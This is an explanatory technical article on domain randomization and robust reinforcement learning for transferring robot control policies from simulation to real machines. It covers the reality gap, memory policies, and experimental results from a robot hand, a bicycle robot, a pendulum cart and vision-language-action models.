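# Domain randomization and robust reinforcement learning across many simulated environments

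## Why train a policy in many simulated worlds instead of one?

Domain randomization and robust reinforcement learning are two methods for training a controller in simulation when nobody knows exactly how the real system will behave. Ordinary training uses one simulated system, the designers' best guess, while these methods use a range of systems. Domain randomization draws a new simulated system at random, usually for each training attempt, and aims for good average performance. Robust reinforcement learning trains the controller to handle the worst system in a set, or an opponent trained to make it fail. Most of the examples come from robotics, where real trials are slow and expensive and every simulator is inaccurate in some way.

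### A robot learning to walk

In reinforcement learning, a program learns by trial and error to increase a score. For example, a four-legged robot learning to walk has a computer that reads the joint angles and the tilt of the body many times a second and sends each motor a target position. The rule that turns readings into commands is the *policy*, usually a neural network. Its weights are random before training, so the robot twitches and falls over. At each time step the robot receives a reward, which adds points for forward speed and subtracts a few for wasted power and many for a fall. An episode is one attempt, from a standing start to a fall or a time limit, and the *return* is the total reward over the episode. The learning algorithm runs many episodes and adjusts the weights so that actions that led to high returns become more likely. The robot develops a gait that nobody programmed,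 because walking earns a higher return than falling.

The mathematical model of such a problem is a Markov decision process, or MDP. Zhao, Peña Queralta and Westerlund (2020), in *Sim-to-Real Transfer in Deep Reinforcement Learning for Robotics*, write it as a set of states, a set of actions, the probabilities of moving from one state to the next under each action, and the rewards. "Markov" refers to the assumption that the present state and action settle the odds of what comes next, whatever happened earlier. For the walking robot the transition probabilities are simply the physics: they say where the body will be a moment after a given push of the legs. (A real robot's sensors show only part of the state, since no sensor reads off the friction of the floor. Strictly, then, the policy acts on observations, and the model is a *partially observable* MDP.)

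A simulator computes those transitions using settings such as the mass of the trunk, the friction of the floor, the strength of the motors, the delay between command and movement, and the colour of the walls if the robot has a camera. One complete set of values for these settings is a *world*, and each world is one MDP. The *nominal world* is the designers' best estimate of the real system.

Training on real robots is slow, and the robots break. Jakobi (1997), in *Evolutionary Robotics and the Radical Envelope of Noise Hypothesis*, cites an experiment in which a small wheeled robot needed 65 hours of running to learn to move about without collisions. The experiment used artificial evolution, which breeds new controllers from the highest-scoring old ones, but reinforcement learning also needs many trials. Somebody also has to power, reset and repair the robot. Simulation removes most of this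 work and delay. *Physical AI* (Physical Intelligence Team of Shanghai AI Laboratory, 2026) reports that the Isaac Gym simulator, which runs both the physics and the learning on one graphics processor, is 100 to 1,000 times faster than older set-ups, and engineers can now train a walking policy for a four-legged robot in minutes. *The Reality Gap in Robotics* (Aljalbout, Xing and colleagues, 2025) lists safety and repeatability as advantages alongside speed and cost. A simulated fall hurts nobody, and researchers can repeat a trial under identical conditions.

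### How a single simulated world misleads

Training in the nominal world produces, at best, the optimal policy for that world. *Zero-shot transfer* means running that policy on the real machine without further training there, and it often fails. The mismatch between the simulator and the real system is called the *reality gap*.

Part of the gap between simulation and reality comes from wrong parameter values. In *Robot Learning from Randomized Simulations*, Muratore, Ramos and colleagues give the example of a simulator with too little friction, where the policy learns motor commands too weak to get the real robot moving. Another part comes from effects that the simulator leaves out. Aljalbout and colleagues give the example of the battery. Motor torque scales with voltage, which sags under load and as the battery ages. Simulators rarely model this, so a policy that works near the limit of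 the motors commands torque that the real motors don't deliver. Other such effects are the play between gear teeth and the time motors take to respond, since most simulators let motors produce torque instantly. These errors also compound, because a slightly wrong step leaves the robot in a slightly wrong pose for the next one.

Training makes simulator errors more harmful because it reinforces any behaviour that increases return, whether that behaviour reflects real skill or exploits an error. *Physical AI* lists typical errors that policies exploit: bodies that sink into each other, spurious kicks from numerical jitter, and contacts that stick where they should slide. The monograph recommends replaying a sample of successful runs with a smaller time step or slightly altered contact settings, and discarding behaviour that no longer succeeds.

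A policy trained in one simulated world can come to rely on details that the real world doesn't share, as a 1995 experiment shows. In *Noise and The Reality Gap*, Jakobi, Husbands and Harvey simulated the Khepera, a two-wheeled robot less than six centimetres across, and evolved small neural networks to steer it around obstacles or towards a lamp. They set the simulated sensor and motor noise to zero, to the level they had measured on the robot, or to double that level, and ran evolution five times for each combination of task and noise level. One controller evolved without noise turned exactly ninety degrees every time, which took the simulated robot round and round the arena and earned a high score. It was also blind on one side, which did no harm as long as the turns were exact. On the real Khepera every turn was different, so the robot never settled into a regular path and ran into things.

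Too much noise in the simulator also hurt performance on the real robot. A lamp-seeking controller from the double-noise simulator drove forward only when noise pushed the inputs from both light sensors above a threshold at the same time. On the real robot, where the noise was smaller, it jittered from side to side and sometimes backed into the rear wall.

The experimenters scored how closely real behaviour matched simulated behaviour on a scale of ten. At the measured noise level, the averages were 8.0 for obstacles and 7.8 for the lamp, compared with 6.2 and 5.6 with no noise and 6.8 and 5.4 with double noise. These exact figures are weak evidence because each condition had only five runs and the experimenters did the scoring themselves. The two failures are better evidence because the experimenters could trace what each controller had come to depend on.

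How well a policy transfers therefore depends on which simulator errors it relies on, as well as on the size of the reality gap. Aljalbout and colleagues distinguish the reality gap, which is the difference between the simulator and the real system, from the *performance gap*, which is the absolute difference between a policy's expected return in simulation and in reality. They argue that closing the reality gap completely is neither feasible nor necessary, since a policy can transfer well if it tolerates the differences. A small performance gap does not mean that a policy is good, since a robot that immediately falls over in both simulation and reality has a gap of about zero. Engineers want a high return on the real machine, and a small performance gap is useful mainly because it makes the simulated return a believable estimate of the real one.

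### One good estimate, or a range

One way to respond is to measure the robot better and train on the improved estimate. This is *system identification*: engineers run the motors through fast reversals, push the robot across the floor, record what happens, and adjust the simulator until it reproduces the recordings. With $\xi$ for the list of simulator parameters and $D$ for the recorded data, *Physical AI* writes the task in Bayesian form as

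$$p(\xi \mid D) \propto p(D \mid \xi)\, p(\xi),$$

where $p(\xi)$ holds what the datasheets and physical limits already imply, and $p(D \mid \xi)$ measures how well the simulator with those parameters matches the data. In practice a single best value is often enough.

Measuring the real robot helps a great deal in calibrating a simulator, but it has limits. Different combinations of motor strength, payload and controller gain can produce nearly identical movements, so recordings may not show which combination is correct. Zhao and colleagues note that the same robot's parameters can shift considerably with temperature, humidity and wear, so a good estimate can become outdated. And if the simulator has no battery model, tuning its existing parameters will not add one.

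The alternative is to accept the uncertainty and train on a range of worlds that should include the real one. Instead of training with a floor friction of 0.6, the robot trains with values from 0.3 to 0.9, and the real floor's friction only has to fall within that range. A trick that depends on one exact value, like the Khepera's ninety-degree turn, fails in most of the training worlds and no longer earns a high reward. But the policy also has to cope with worlds it will never encounter after training, and it may do worse in the real one than a policy made for it. Training on a range also doesn't guarantee that the policy can handle an effect missing from every training world.

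Engineers commonly measure first, then randomize over what the measurements leave uncertain. *Physical AI* reports that legged locomotion policies trained entirely in simulation, with randomized physics and motor models learned from data, now routinely transfer to real robots without further training. Measurement and randomization therefore both contribute to this success. Robots that handle objects, where contact and deformation matter more, typically still need some real data.

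### The family of worlds

Muratore and colleagues put the idea into a form that most of the theory shares. Collect the simulator's settings in a parameter vector $\xi$, with one entry for mass, one for friction, one for delay and so on. Each value of $\xi$ picks out one MDP,

$$M_\xi = (S, A, P_\xi, \mu_\xi, r, \gamma).$$

Here the states $S$, the actions $A$ and the reward function $r$ stay the same from world to world, while the transition probabilities $P_\xi$ and the distribution of starting states $\mu_\xi$ may change. (Their full definition allows states, actions and rewards to vary too.) The discount factor $\gamma$, a number from 0 to 1, makes later rewards count for less when it is below 1. The expected return of a policy $\pi$ in world $\xi$ is then

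$$J(\pi, \xi) = \mathbb{E}\Big[\sum_{t=0}^{T-1} \gamma^t\, r(s_t, a_t)\Big],$$

with the average running over the chance events in an episode of $T$ steps.

Training in the nominal world $\hat\xi$ maximizes $J(\pi, \hat\xi)$. Randomized training maximizes the average return over worlds drawn from a *randomization distribution* $p$:

$$\max_\pi\; \mathbb{E}_{\xi \sim p}\,[J(\pi, \xi)].$$

Robust training maximizes the return in the worst world of an *uncertainty set* $\Xi$:

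$$\max_\pi\; \min_{\xi \in \Xi} J(\pi, \xi).$$

The *specialist* for a world is the best policy for that world alone. A policy's *regret* in a world is the specialist's return there minus the policy's own. We can use these terms to compare a broad policy with a narrow one. Suppose, for example, that only three gaits are possible, that the floor is equally likely to be slippery, medium or grippy, and that the designers' best guess is medium.

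| Gait | Slippery | Medium | Grippy | Average | Worst | Largest regret |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Long stride | 10 | 100 | 90 | 67 | 10 | 60 |
| Moderate stride | 60 | 85 | 85 | 77 | 60 | 15 |
| Shuffle | 70 | 70 | 70 | 70 | 70 | 30 |

Nominal training produces the long stride, which fails on a slippery floor. Randomized training produces the moderate stride, and robust training produces the shuffle. On a medium floor, the moderate stride scores 15 points lower than the long stride, and the shuffle scores 30 points lower.

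There is also a statistical reason to want many worlds. Suppose the designers draw $n$ worlds and choose the policy with the highest average return over those $n$. On average that score flatters the policy:

$$\mathbb{E}\Big[\max_\pi \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} J(\pi, \xi_i)\Big] \;\ge\; \max_\pi\; \mathbb{E}_{\xi \sim p}\,[J(\pi, \xi)].$$

On the left, the policy is chosen after the worlds are drawn, so it can exploit chance features of that sample, while on the right it is chosen before the draw. Muratore and colleagues call the excess of the left side over the right the simulation optimization bias, and report that it is always optimistic and shrinks, in expectation, as the number of worlds grows. The bias is largest when training uses a single drawn world ($n = 1$). The result assumes that the real world comes from the same distribution as the training worlds, which a designer with an incomplete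 simulator cannot take for granted.

### Where the idea came from

Randomized simulation is older than deep learning. The roboticist Rodney Brooks warned in 1992 that programs which worked on simulated robots would almost certainly fail on real ones, and the Khepera experiments were partly an answer to him. (Muratore and colleagues credit the term "reality gap" to a 2010 paper by Koos and co-workers, but it already stands in the title of the 1995 one.)

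Two years later Jakobi turned the lesson about noise into a method. He argued that a simulator models only some features of the world, and models even those inaccurately. His "base set" consists of the interactions between robot and surroundings that the desired behaviour should rely on. Everything else is in the program only because a simulation has to return some value. For example, if a sensor gives a reading between 0 and 13 when it points in a certain direction, and the programmer always returns 7, a controller can come to rely on a regularity that may not exist in reality. Jakobi varied such details at random from trial to trial, so that a controller depending on them would score unreliably and lose out to others. He also varied the base set itself, to force controllers to tolerate inaccurate modelling. He hypothesized that under those conditions it does not matter how inaccurate or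 incomplete the simulation is. He reported success with a memory task on the Khepera and with a gantry robot that told a triangle from a square and steered towards it. The hypothesis depends on the designer spotting every accidental regularity in the program, which Jakobi called the hardest part.

Jakobi's best-known walking robot is weaker evidence for randomization than it might seem, because its simulator needed no random variation. The scoring rule rewarded only orderly walking, which was the one behavior the simulator's very simple physics got roughly right. *Running Across the Reality Gap* (1998) describes the robot, which had eight legs and sixteen motors. Evolving a controller in simulation took about 14 hours of computing, whereas evolving one in the real world would have taken more than 11 weeks. Jakobi reported that the controllers walked satisfactorily on the real robot, but its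 legs had no position sensors to record this.

These early studies mostly added noise to sensors and motors or varied incidental details. The deep-learning work that revived the approach in the 2010s randomized the simulator's physical and visual parameters directly.

The worst-case approach has separate origins in control engineering and operations research. Control engineers had long practised robust control, which means designing controllers with guarantees for every system within stated bounds of a nominal model. Operations researchers use MDPs to plan tasks such as stock-keeping and maintenance. They estimate the transition probabilities from limited records, and a small error in the estimates can change which policy is best. In a robust MDP, they replace the estimated probabilities with a set of possible ones and look for the policy that does best under the least favourable member of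 the set. Robust reinforcement learning applies the same aim to policies learned from trials, and accounts for both modelling errors and outside disturbances.

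## How does domain randomization work, and does it transfer to real machines?

Domain randomization adds a step to ordinary reinforcement learning that changes the simulator's settings between copies of the simulator or between episodes. The reward, network and learning algorithm can all stay the same. Only hardware trials can show whether the resulting policy works on a real machine. OpenAI ran an unusually well-documented set of trials on a robot hand in 2018, and several teams have published new ones in 2026.

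### The training loop

Training runs many copies of the simulator side by side and repeats four steps:

1. The program draws a parameter vector $\xi_i$ from the randomization distribution $p$ for each copy $i$, so that one copy has a slippery floor, another a heavy trunk, and so on.
2. The same policy acts in every copy for a short stretch, and the program records the observations, actions and rewards.
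3. The learning algorithm estimates which actions led to more reward than expected, and changes the network's weights to make those actions more likely, averaging over all the copies.
4. Copies whose episode has ended restart, usually in a newly drawn world, and the loop continues with the updated policy.

The objective is still the average return $\mathbb{E}_{\xi \sim p}\,[J(\pi_\theta, \xi)]$, with $\theta$ for the network's weights. Step 3 moves the weights along an estimate of its gradient, computed from $N$ copies:

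$$\nabla_\theta\, \mathbb{E}_{\xi \sim p}\,[J(\pi_\theta, \xi)] \;\approx\; \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\sum_{t} \nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(a^i_t \mid o^i_t)\; \hat A^i_t.$$

Here $o^i_t$ and $a^i_t$ are the observation and action at step $t$ in copy $i$. The advantage $\hat A^i_t$ estimates how much better that action turned out than the policy's usual behaviour in the same situation. Ordinary reinforcement learning uses the same formula with one world in every copy. (The hand and the bicycle robot described below both use proximal policy optimization, or PPO, which also limits how far the policy can move in one update.)

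The policy doesn't receive $\xi$ as an input. It has to act on sensor readings alone, because the real robot will have nothing else. PPO also trains a value network to predict future reward, and these predictions supply the "expected" in step 3. Engineers discard the value network after training, so its inputs can include hidden information, such as exact positions and speeds that the real sensors can't measure reliably.

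Large-scale training can run on modest hardware. Jenelten, Ishtaweera and colleagues (2026), in *Autonomous Trail Racing with a Bicycle Robot*, ran 4,096 copies of the simulation on a single graphics card. Each update used 24 time steps from every copy, and the policy acts 50 times a second, so one update covered about 33 minutes of simulated riding. The full run of 16,000 updates covered about one simulated year.

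### Appearance and physics

Visual randomization changes what the cameras see but not the physics. It usually varies the textures of walls and tables, the colour and position of the lights, and the position of the camera. In *Grounding Sim-to-Real Generalization in Robotic Manipulation*, Jin, Zhu and colleagues (2026) drew from 11,000 surface textures and scattered irrelevant objects from a library of 731 across the table. The aim is to vary the images so widely that the real room looks like one more variation, even though no image is expected to match it.

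Dynamics randomization changes the transition probabilities $P_\xi$ by varying mass, friction, motor strength or the delay between command and movement. Engineers usually also add sensor noise, although it affects the observations and not the motion itself. The table compares the ranges for the bicycle robot with those that *Learning Dexterous In-Hand Manipulation* (Andrychowicz, Baker and colleagues, 2018) used for OpenAI's robot hand. "Times" means a multiple of the nominal value.

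| Setting | Bicycle robot, 2026 | Robot hand, 2018 |
|---|---|---|
| Surface friction | coefficient 0.5 to 1.2 | 0.7 to 1.3 times |
| Mass | 0.9 to 1.1 times | 0.5 to 1.5 times |
| Centre of mass | up to 3 cm off along each axis | fixed |
| Resistance in the joints | added friction, 0 to 0.03 | damping 0.3 to 3 times |
| Motor gain | fixed | 0.75 to 1.5 times |
| Size of the object | no object | 0.95 to 1.05 times |
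| Gravity | fixed | random offset on each axis, scale 0.4 m/s² |
| Disturbances | a jolt of up to 0.6 m/s every 2 to 12 s; an outside force of up to 2 N | small random forces on the object |
| Delay of commands | none listed | added |

Jenelten and colleagues also tried varying the motor gains and saw no clear benefit on the real robot. They randomized fewer settings than earlier work on the same robot because a short list was easier to tune, and they used wider ranges.

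The sensor noise added in training imitates particular faults. The robot builds a height map of the ground ahead and labels each point as trail or not trail. In training, the heights are wrong by up to 8 cm, and 4% of the trail labels flip at random. There is also a 20% chance that a whole band of the map loses its trail labels, as happens on the real robot when something blocks its view.

How often the values change also matters. For the hand, the simulator drew new physics values at the start of each episode and held them fixed, while part of the sensor noise changed at every step. For the bicycle, the simulator set each copy's friction and mass once at startup, so the variety came from having 4,096 copies.

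### From drones to a hand

The first well-known deep-learning results came from visual randomization. In 2016 Sadeghi and Levine flew a drone with a vision policy trained in simulation. In 2017 Tobin and co-workers trained a network with random textures, lighting and camera settings, and it located real objects for a robot to grasp. Locating an object doesn't require knowing its weight or friction, but other groups soon randomized the dynamics as well, and by 2018 they had transferred walking and grasping policies to fairly simple robots. Jenelten and colleagues recount that a learned policy beat expert human pilots at drone racing in 2023, and they cite a study that names robustness from domain randomization as one reason reinforcement learning came to dominate that field.

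OpenAI picked a much more complicated machine. The Shadow Dexterous Hand has five fingers and 24 degrees of freedom, and tendons move its joints. A block lies on the palm, and the hand has to turn it to a target orientation. After each success a new target appears. The run ends when the hand drops the block, spends 80 seconds on one target or completes 50 rotations, and the score is the number of consecutive successes. The reward at each step was

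$$r_t = d_t - d_{t+1},$$

where $d_t$ is the angle still to go before the step and $d_{t+1}$ the angle after it. Reaching a target added 5 points and dropping the block cost 20.

Andrychowicz and colleagues knew that calibration could not fix some of their simulator's errors. It applied torque directly at the joints, without tendons, and treated all contacts as rigid, although real contacts deform. So besides the ranges in the table, they added rough imitations of missing effects, including play in the motors and moments when the motion-capture system loses a marker. They also didn't give the policy readings from the hand's fingertip touch sensors, because those readings depend on temperature and air pressure, which would have been hard to simulate. The policy received fingertip positions from motion capture instead.

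For training, 384 machines generated about two years of simulated experience per hour. The team then ran each policy 100 times in simulation and ten times on the real hand.

| Task | Median in simulation | Median on the real hand | Lowest and highest real trial |
|---|---|---|---|
| Block, tracked by motion capture | 50 | 13 | 1 and 50 |
| Block, with one wrist joint locked | 50 | 28.5 | 9 and 50 |
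| Block, tracked by cameras | 33 | 11.5 | 1 and 46 |
| Eight-sided prism | 30 | 5 | 1 and 27 |

The policies transferred to real machines but performed much worse there. For the motion-capture block, the mean score fell from 43.4 in simulation to 18.8 on the real one. The simulation medians of 50 understate the loss because no trial could score higher than 50.

A separate network, trained only on randomized rendered images, estimated the block's position and orientation from three cameras. On real images, its average error rose from 2.7 to 5.0 degrees in orientation and from 3.1 to 9.3 millimetres in position. Even so, the median fell only from 13 to 11.5 when cameras replaced motion capture.

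Some failures came from things missing in the training simulations. The edge of an object sometimes caught in a screw hole on the real hand that the simulated hand didn't have. The hand managed only a few rotations in a row with a ball, and the team suspected this was partly because they had never randomized the settings that govern rolling.

### What each ingredient contributed

To find out which randomizations mattered, the team trained four more policies, each without some or all of them. They alternated the policies' trials on the same hand because it often broke and repairs changed how it behaved. They also trained two versions without memory, which acted only on the current observation. The main policy was a recurrent network, which carries information forward from earlier observations.

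The medians are rough with only ten trials per policy, so the last column of the table below uses all the data. It compares every trial of the main policy with every trial of the other policy and counts how many of the 100 pairs the main policy wins, with a tie counting as half a win. A value of 50 would mean no difference.

| Policy | Median | The ten trials | Pairs won by the main policy |
|---|---|---|---|
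| Main policy: all randomizations, with memory | 13 | 50, 41, 29, 27, 14, 12, 6, 4, 4, 1 | |
| No observation noise | 8.5 | 45, 35, 23, 11, 9, 8, 7, 6, 6, 1 | 53.5 |
| No physics randomization | 2 | 7, 7, 7, 3, 2, 2, 2, 2, 2, 1 | 81.5 |
| No imitation of missing effects | 2 | 16, 7, 3, 3, 2, 2, 1, 1, 0, 0 | 85 |
| No randomization at all | 0 | 6, 2, 2, 1, 0, 0, 0, 0, 0, 0 | 94 |
| All randomizations, no memory in the policy | 3.5 | 15, 7, 6, 5, 4, 3, 3, 2, 2, 0 | 77.5 |
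| All randomizations, no memory in the policy or value network | 3 | 15, 8, 6, 5, 3, 3, 2, 2, 2, 0 | 78.5 |

The gap between full randomization and none is far too large to be chance in ten trials. Leaving out either physics randomization or the imitated effects lowered the median to 2, so both were necessary. The effect of observation noise is unclear in this set-up, probably because motion capture is so accurate. With the noisier cameras, leaving out observation noise lowered the median from 11.5 to 3.5.

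The main policy's results ranged from 1 to 50 over ten trials, so its median of 13 could easily have been 8 or 20 in another ten. Every comparison in the table uses those same ten trials as its baseline. Each row also comes from a single trained policy, so the trials don't measure how much a second training run would have differed, although the team reported almost no instability in training.

The memory comparison is somewhat weaker than the others because the team collected those rows at different times, but results from simulation support it. Without randomization, policies with and without memory learned equally fast and performed equally well. Memory helped only once the worlds varied. After five seconds of handling a simulated block, the network's memory could be used to predict correctly whether the block was larger or smaller than average in 80% of cases, compared with about half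 by guessing. The policy therefore seems to store some information about the world it is in.

Randomization also made training take far longer. In the plain simulator, the policy learned to turn the block with about 3 years of simulated experience, or 1.5 hours of computing. It needed about 100 years of experience, or 50 hours of computing, to perform as well in the fully randomized simulator.

OpenAI's follow-up in 2019 used a hand to manipulate a Rubik's cube, with ranges that widened automatically during training.

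### A bicycle robot that fell at once

The Ultra Mobility Vehicle is a riderless bicycle robot with a driven rear wheel, a steering fork and a jointed upper body that it swings to balance and jump. Its policy trained on 46 km of computer-generated mountain-bike trail and, unlike the hand's, has no memory.

Jenelten and colleagues trained one version of their policy without randomization or sensor noise and compared it in simulation with a randomized version trained for the same length of time. Over five levels of difficulty, the version without randomization stayed upright in 88% to 97% of runs, and the randomized one in 78% to 94%. Their average speeds were 2.6 and 2.7 metres per second, respectively. But on the real robot, policies trained without randomization vibrated strongly and fell immediately. The team doesn't report how many attempts it made, and because it removed noise and physical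 variation together, we can't tell which one prevents the vibration. The comparison does show that a high score in the nominal simulator is not evidence that a policy will transfer.

Xu and Tran (2026), in *Zero-shot Transfer of Reinforcement Learning Control Policies for the Swing-Up and Stabilization*, had a similar accident with a simpler machine. Their controller has to swing a hanging pendulum upright by driving a motorized cart back and forth along a track. A controller trained in a single noise-free model did this well in simulation. In the laboratory it flipped the motor voltage between about −10 and +10 volts in less than a twentieth of a second, and it broke a plastic wheel within two seconds. Xu and Tran suspect that sensor noise and errors in the model were the cause. They eventually got a swing-up controller that worked in all their experiments by combining randomization, which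 they increased gradually during training, with a filter that smoothed the motor commands. They considered the filter critical for protecting the equipment.

On the same cart, a second controller only had to keep the pendulum balanced once it was upright. It trained on an accurate model without randomization, transferred directly, and recovered from taps that tilted the pendulum by up to about 14 degrees. An accurate model can therefore be enough when the task is gentle and the system stays close to one position. Swinging the pendulum up involves large, fast movements, so modelling errors can matter more.

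The bicycle policies trained with randomization transferred to the real robot, and the team measured the remaining gap by running each policy on the same course in simulation and in reality. On an indoor course with a slalom, a ramp, a gap and a staircase, the robot succeeded in 99% of simulated runs and 8 of 10 real ones. These results came after several months of adjusting the randomization and the course. On a flat indoor circuit with a small ramp, a second policy averaged 6.1 seconds per lap in simulation and 6.85 in reality, where it completed 130 laps in a row.

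Outdoors the robot was much less reliable. It covered a 969-metre trail in Zurich, but only in six separate stretches, which the team selected from 79 runs and which totalled 946 metres by the robot's own estimate. Excluding one bad day, the median run was about 74 metres. Of the 67 failures the team analysed, 23 began when the robot strayed off the track, 20 when a wheel slipped, 14 when it hit a narrow obstacle, and 10 when the height map was wrong. The wheels slipped even though friction was one of the randomized settings and the team had deliberately chosen a cautious range for it. More physics randomization would probably not have helped with the narrow obstacles, since roots and thin trunks were too small to appear in the height map.

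Transfer to real machines is more advanced for legged robots. The *Physical AI* monograph describes transferring walking policies without real training data as routine. But that claim covers walking, and a policy that does well in simulation still needs a test on hardware. Jenelten and colleagues applied their trail-riding method to a simulated four-legged robot, which completed the upper part of the trail in 81% of runs. They did not expect the result to transfer as it stood, because the robot climbed with its knees and ran with one front leg locked. They also tried their camera software on a real humanoid, which used it to avoid taped-off areas of a factory floor, but they give no success rate.

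### Models that follow written instructions

Robots that handle objects now often use *vision-language-action models*. These are large networks that take camera images and a written instruction, such as "stack the two bowls", and produce motor commands. They usually learn by imitating demonstrations and not from reward, so the randomized objective becomes an average error. Jin and colleagues write it as

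$$\mathcal{L} = \mathbb{E}_{\xi \sim p}\big[\, \mathbb{E}_{x \sim p(x \mid \xi)}\; \ell(f_\phi(x), y)\,\big],$$

where $x$ is an observation from world $\xi$, $f_\phi(x)$ is the model's action, $y$ is the demonstrated action and $\ell$ measures the difference between them.

Jin and colleagues used this set-up to measure each kind of randomization's contribution separately, in a study with more than 10,000 real trials. They trained a model on 100 simulated demonstrations for each of five tasks, such as pressing a bell or placing a cup on a coaster. Then they tested it on a real two-armed robot while varying the background, lighting, objects and clutter. The table gives the real success rate as a simple average over the five tasks.

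| What varied in training | Real success rate |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 7% |
| Clutter on the table | 8% |
| Lighting | 13% |
| Background textures | 15% |
| Camera position, by up to 1 cm | 21% |
| Table height, by up to 3 cm | 27% |
| All five | 38% |

The two geometric changes, to camera position and table height, helped most, although they were at most a few centimetres. The real tests didn't deliberately vary either one, so these gains can't come simply from practising the test conditions. Jin and colleagues think that varied geometry strengthens the link between what the model sees and how it moves. The simulated camera and table may also have been slightly misplaced relative to the real ones, and a model trained with fixed positions may not have been able to tolerate the error.

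The averages hide large differences between tasks. With all five factors, the robot stacked two bowls in 63% of trials but hit a block with a hammer in only 12%.

Changing the scene more often helped too. When the simulator moved the camera at every step instead of once per episode, the average success rate rose from 21% to 27%. When it changed background textures at every step, the rate rose from 15% to 21%. Changing the lighting at every step made little difference. The table height had to stay constant within an episode, because a table that moves mid-grasp makes the task incoherent.

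Reinforcement learning also improved transfer, even without randomization. In a separate experiment, Jin and colleagues started from a model trained by imitation, which succeeded in 5.6% of real trials. Further training by reinforcement learning in the simulator without randomization raised this to 33.4%, and adding randomization to that stage raised it to 42.8%. Randomization therefore added only about 9 percentage points on top of reinforcement learning, compared with about 31 in the imitation experiment. The benefits may partly overlap, because trial and error also takes a model through situations that the demonstrations never covered.

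Mobile robots also have to navigate. In *SimVLA*, Baik and Lee (2026) trained a two-armed robot on wheels to do kitchen tasks using only simulated data, including about 2,800 hours in its main action dataset. They varied the kitchen layouts, furniture heights, materials and object shapes, and calibrated the simulated robot against the real one. In real rooms, the robot completed an average of 54.4% of a task's subgoals. This measure, called task progress, gives credit for partly finished tasks, so it can't be compared directly with the success rates above.

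Their comparison with real training data is more informative. They fine-tuned π0.5, an existing vision-language-action model, on 200 real demonstrations per task from a mock kitchen. It reached 67.8% progress in that kitchen, but only 21.3% in a pantry and 29% in a real home. The simulation-trained model performed more consistently across the three places, and even in the mock kitchen it did better than a version of π0.5 trained on 50 demonstrations per task. A model trained on real data from a single room can therefore generalize as poorly as one trained in a single simulated world. It is harder to say how much of the simulation-trained model's advantage comes from the varied kitchens, because its training also included questions and answers about the scenes, as well as recordings of its own attempts in other simulators.

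## Does the policy compromise between worlds or work out which one it is in?

A policy can do well across many worlds by settling on one behaviour that works tolerably in all of them, like the moderate stride in the gait example. Alternatively, it can use its first observations to infer which world it is in and adapt its behaviour to that world. The second approach requires a *memory policy*, whose actions depend on past observations and actions as well as the present observation. Trained memory policies usually compromise at first and specialize as they gather evidence, but they still have to compromise between worlds they can't tell apart.

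### A ten-step example

Suppose two worlds are equally likely and an episode has ten steps. Action L pays 1 in the first world and 0 in the second, action R does the reverse, and the policy observes each payment. A specialist earns 10. A memory policy has to guess on the first step and is right half the time, but the first payment reveals the world, so it earns 0.5 + 9 = 9.5 on average. A memoryless policy that plays L with probability $q$ earns $10q$ in the first world and $10(1-q)$ in the second, which averages 5 whatever $q$ is. (This assumes that its present observation doesn't include the last action and payment, which would amount to a one-step memory.)

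Now make the payments noisy, so that the right action pays 1 with probability 0.7 and the wrong action with probability 0.3. A payment after L, or no payment after R, is evidence for the first world. If $d$ is the number of such observations minus the number pointing the other way, Bayes' rule gives

$$P(\text{first world} \mid \text{history}) = \frac{1}{1 + (3/7)^d}.$$

One observation raises the probability of a world from 50% to only 70%, and passing 90% takes three more observations for that world than for the other. With L and R, the memory policy does best by playing the action that currently looks better.

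| Chance that the right and wrong actions pay | Specialist | Memory policy | Memoryless policy | Chance that the memory policy is right at step ten |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100% and 0% | 10 | 9.5 | 5 | 100% |
| 70% and 30% | 7 | 6.1 | 5 | 90% |
| 60% and 40% | 6 | 5.3 | 5 | 73% |

When rewards have no noise, a policy with memory closes 90% of the gap between the memoryless policy and the specialist. With the noisiest rewards it closes only 30%, because the episode is nearly over before the policy has much evidence about which world it is in.

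Suppose the policy also has a third action, T, which gives no reward but reveals the world for certain. With reward rates of 70% and 30%, playing T once and then the right action nine times yields an average of 9 × 0.7 = 6.3, compared with 6.1 without T. The best policy therefore gives up its first reward to learn which world it is in. In a three-step episode, T would not be worth using, because the average total would be 1.4 instead of about 1.7.

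### The unknown world as a hidden state

A robot faces the same problem with friction or mass, which its sensors don't measure. We can treat its body position $s_t$ and the parameter vector $\xi$ together as the state, with $\xi$ drawn at the start of each episode and held constant. Because $\xi$ is hidden, the problem is partially observable even when every joint sensor is perfect.

What the policy can know about $\xi$ is a probability distribution, called the *belief*. If the states themselves are visible, the belief after $t$ steps is

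$$b_t(\xi) \;\propto\; p(\xi) \prod_{k=0}^{t-1} P_\xi(s_{k+1} \mid s_k, a_k),$$

which is the Bayesian formula for system identification again, with the randomization distribution as the starting point and the episode so far as the data. The best achievable return from step $t$ then satisfies

$$V_t(s, b) = \max_a\; \mathbb{E}\big[\, r_t + \gamma\, V_{t+1}(s', b')\,\big],$$

with the average running over worlds drawn from $b$ and the next states $s'$ they produce. The action affects the next belief $b'$ as well as the reward and the next state. That is why an action like T can be worth taking.

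Eschmann, Albani and Loianno (2025), in *RAPTOR*, apply this formulation, known as a Bayes-adaptive partially observable MDP, to quadrotor drones. They show that a policy that knew both the state and the parameters would not need the past to choose the best action. Without the parameters, every earlier observation and action may be informative. For example, if each motor command takes effect one step late, the policy can detect the delay only by comparing commands with later movements.

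A memoryless policy can't make that comparison, so it acts cautiously. Eschmann and colleagues describe a tilted drone in a position that a weak drone could barely survive. The memoryless policy has to take the rescue action every time, even when the drone it is flying has more than enough power.

### Recurrent networks

Nobody computes the exact belief for a robot with dozens of unknown parameters. Instead, a recurrent network carries a vector between steps and updates it with each new observation and action. Training shapes the update so that the vector keeps information that helps earn reward.

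Peng, Andrychowicz and colleagues (2017), in *Sim-to-Real Transfer of Robotic Control with Dynamics Randomization*, tested this on a seven-jointed arm that pushes a puck to a target on a table. They randomized 95 parameters, including the mass of every link, the puck's friction and the time between actions. Their policy used an LSTM, a type of recurrent network. The value network received the true parameters during training, but the policy never did. The reward was −1 at every step until the puck was within 7 cm of its target.

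| Policy | Success in simulation | Success on the real arm | Real trials |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recurrent, randomized training | 91% | 89% | 28 |
| Memoryless, plus the last 8 states and actions | 87% | 70% | 20 |
| Memoryless, randomized training | 83% | 67% | 12 |
| Memoryless, trained in one world | 51% | 0% | 10 |

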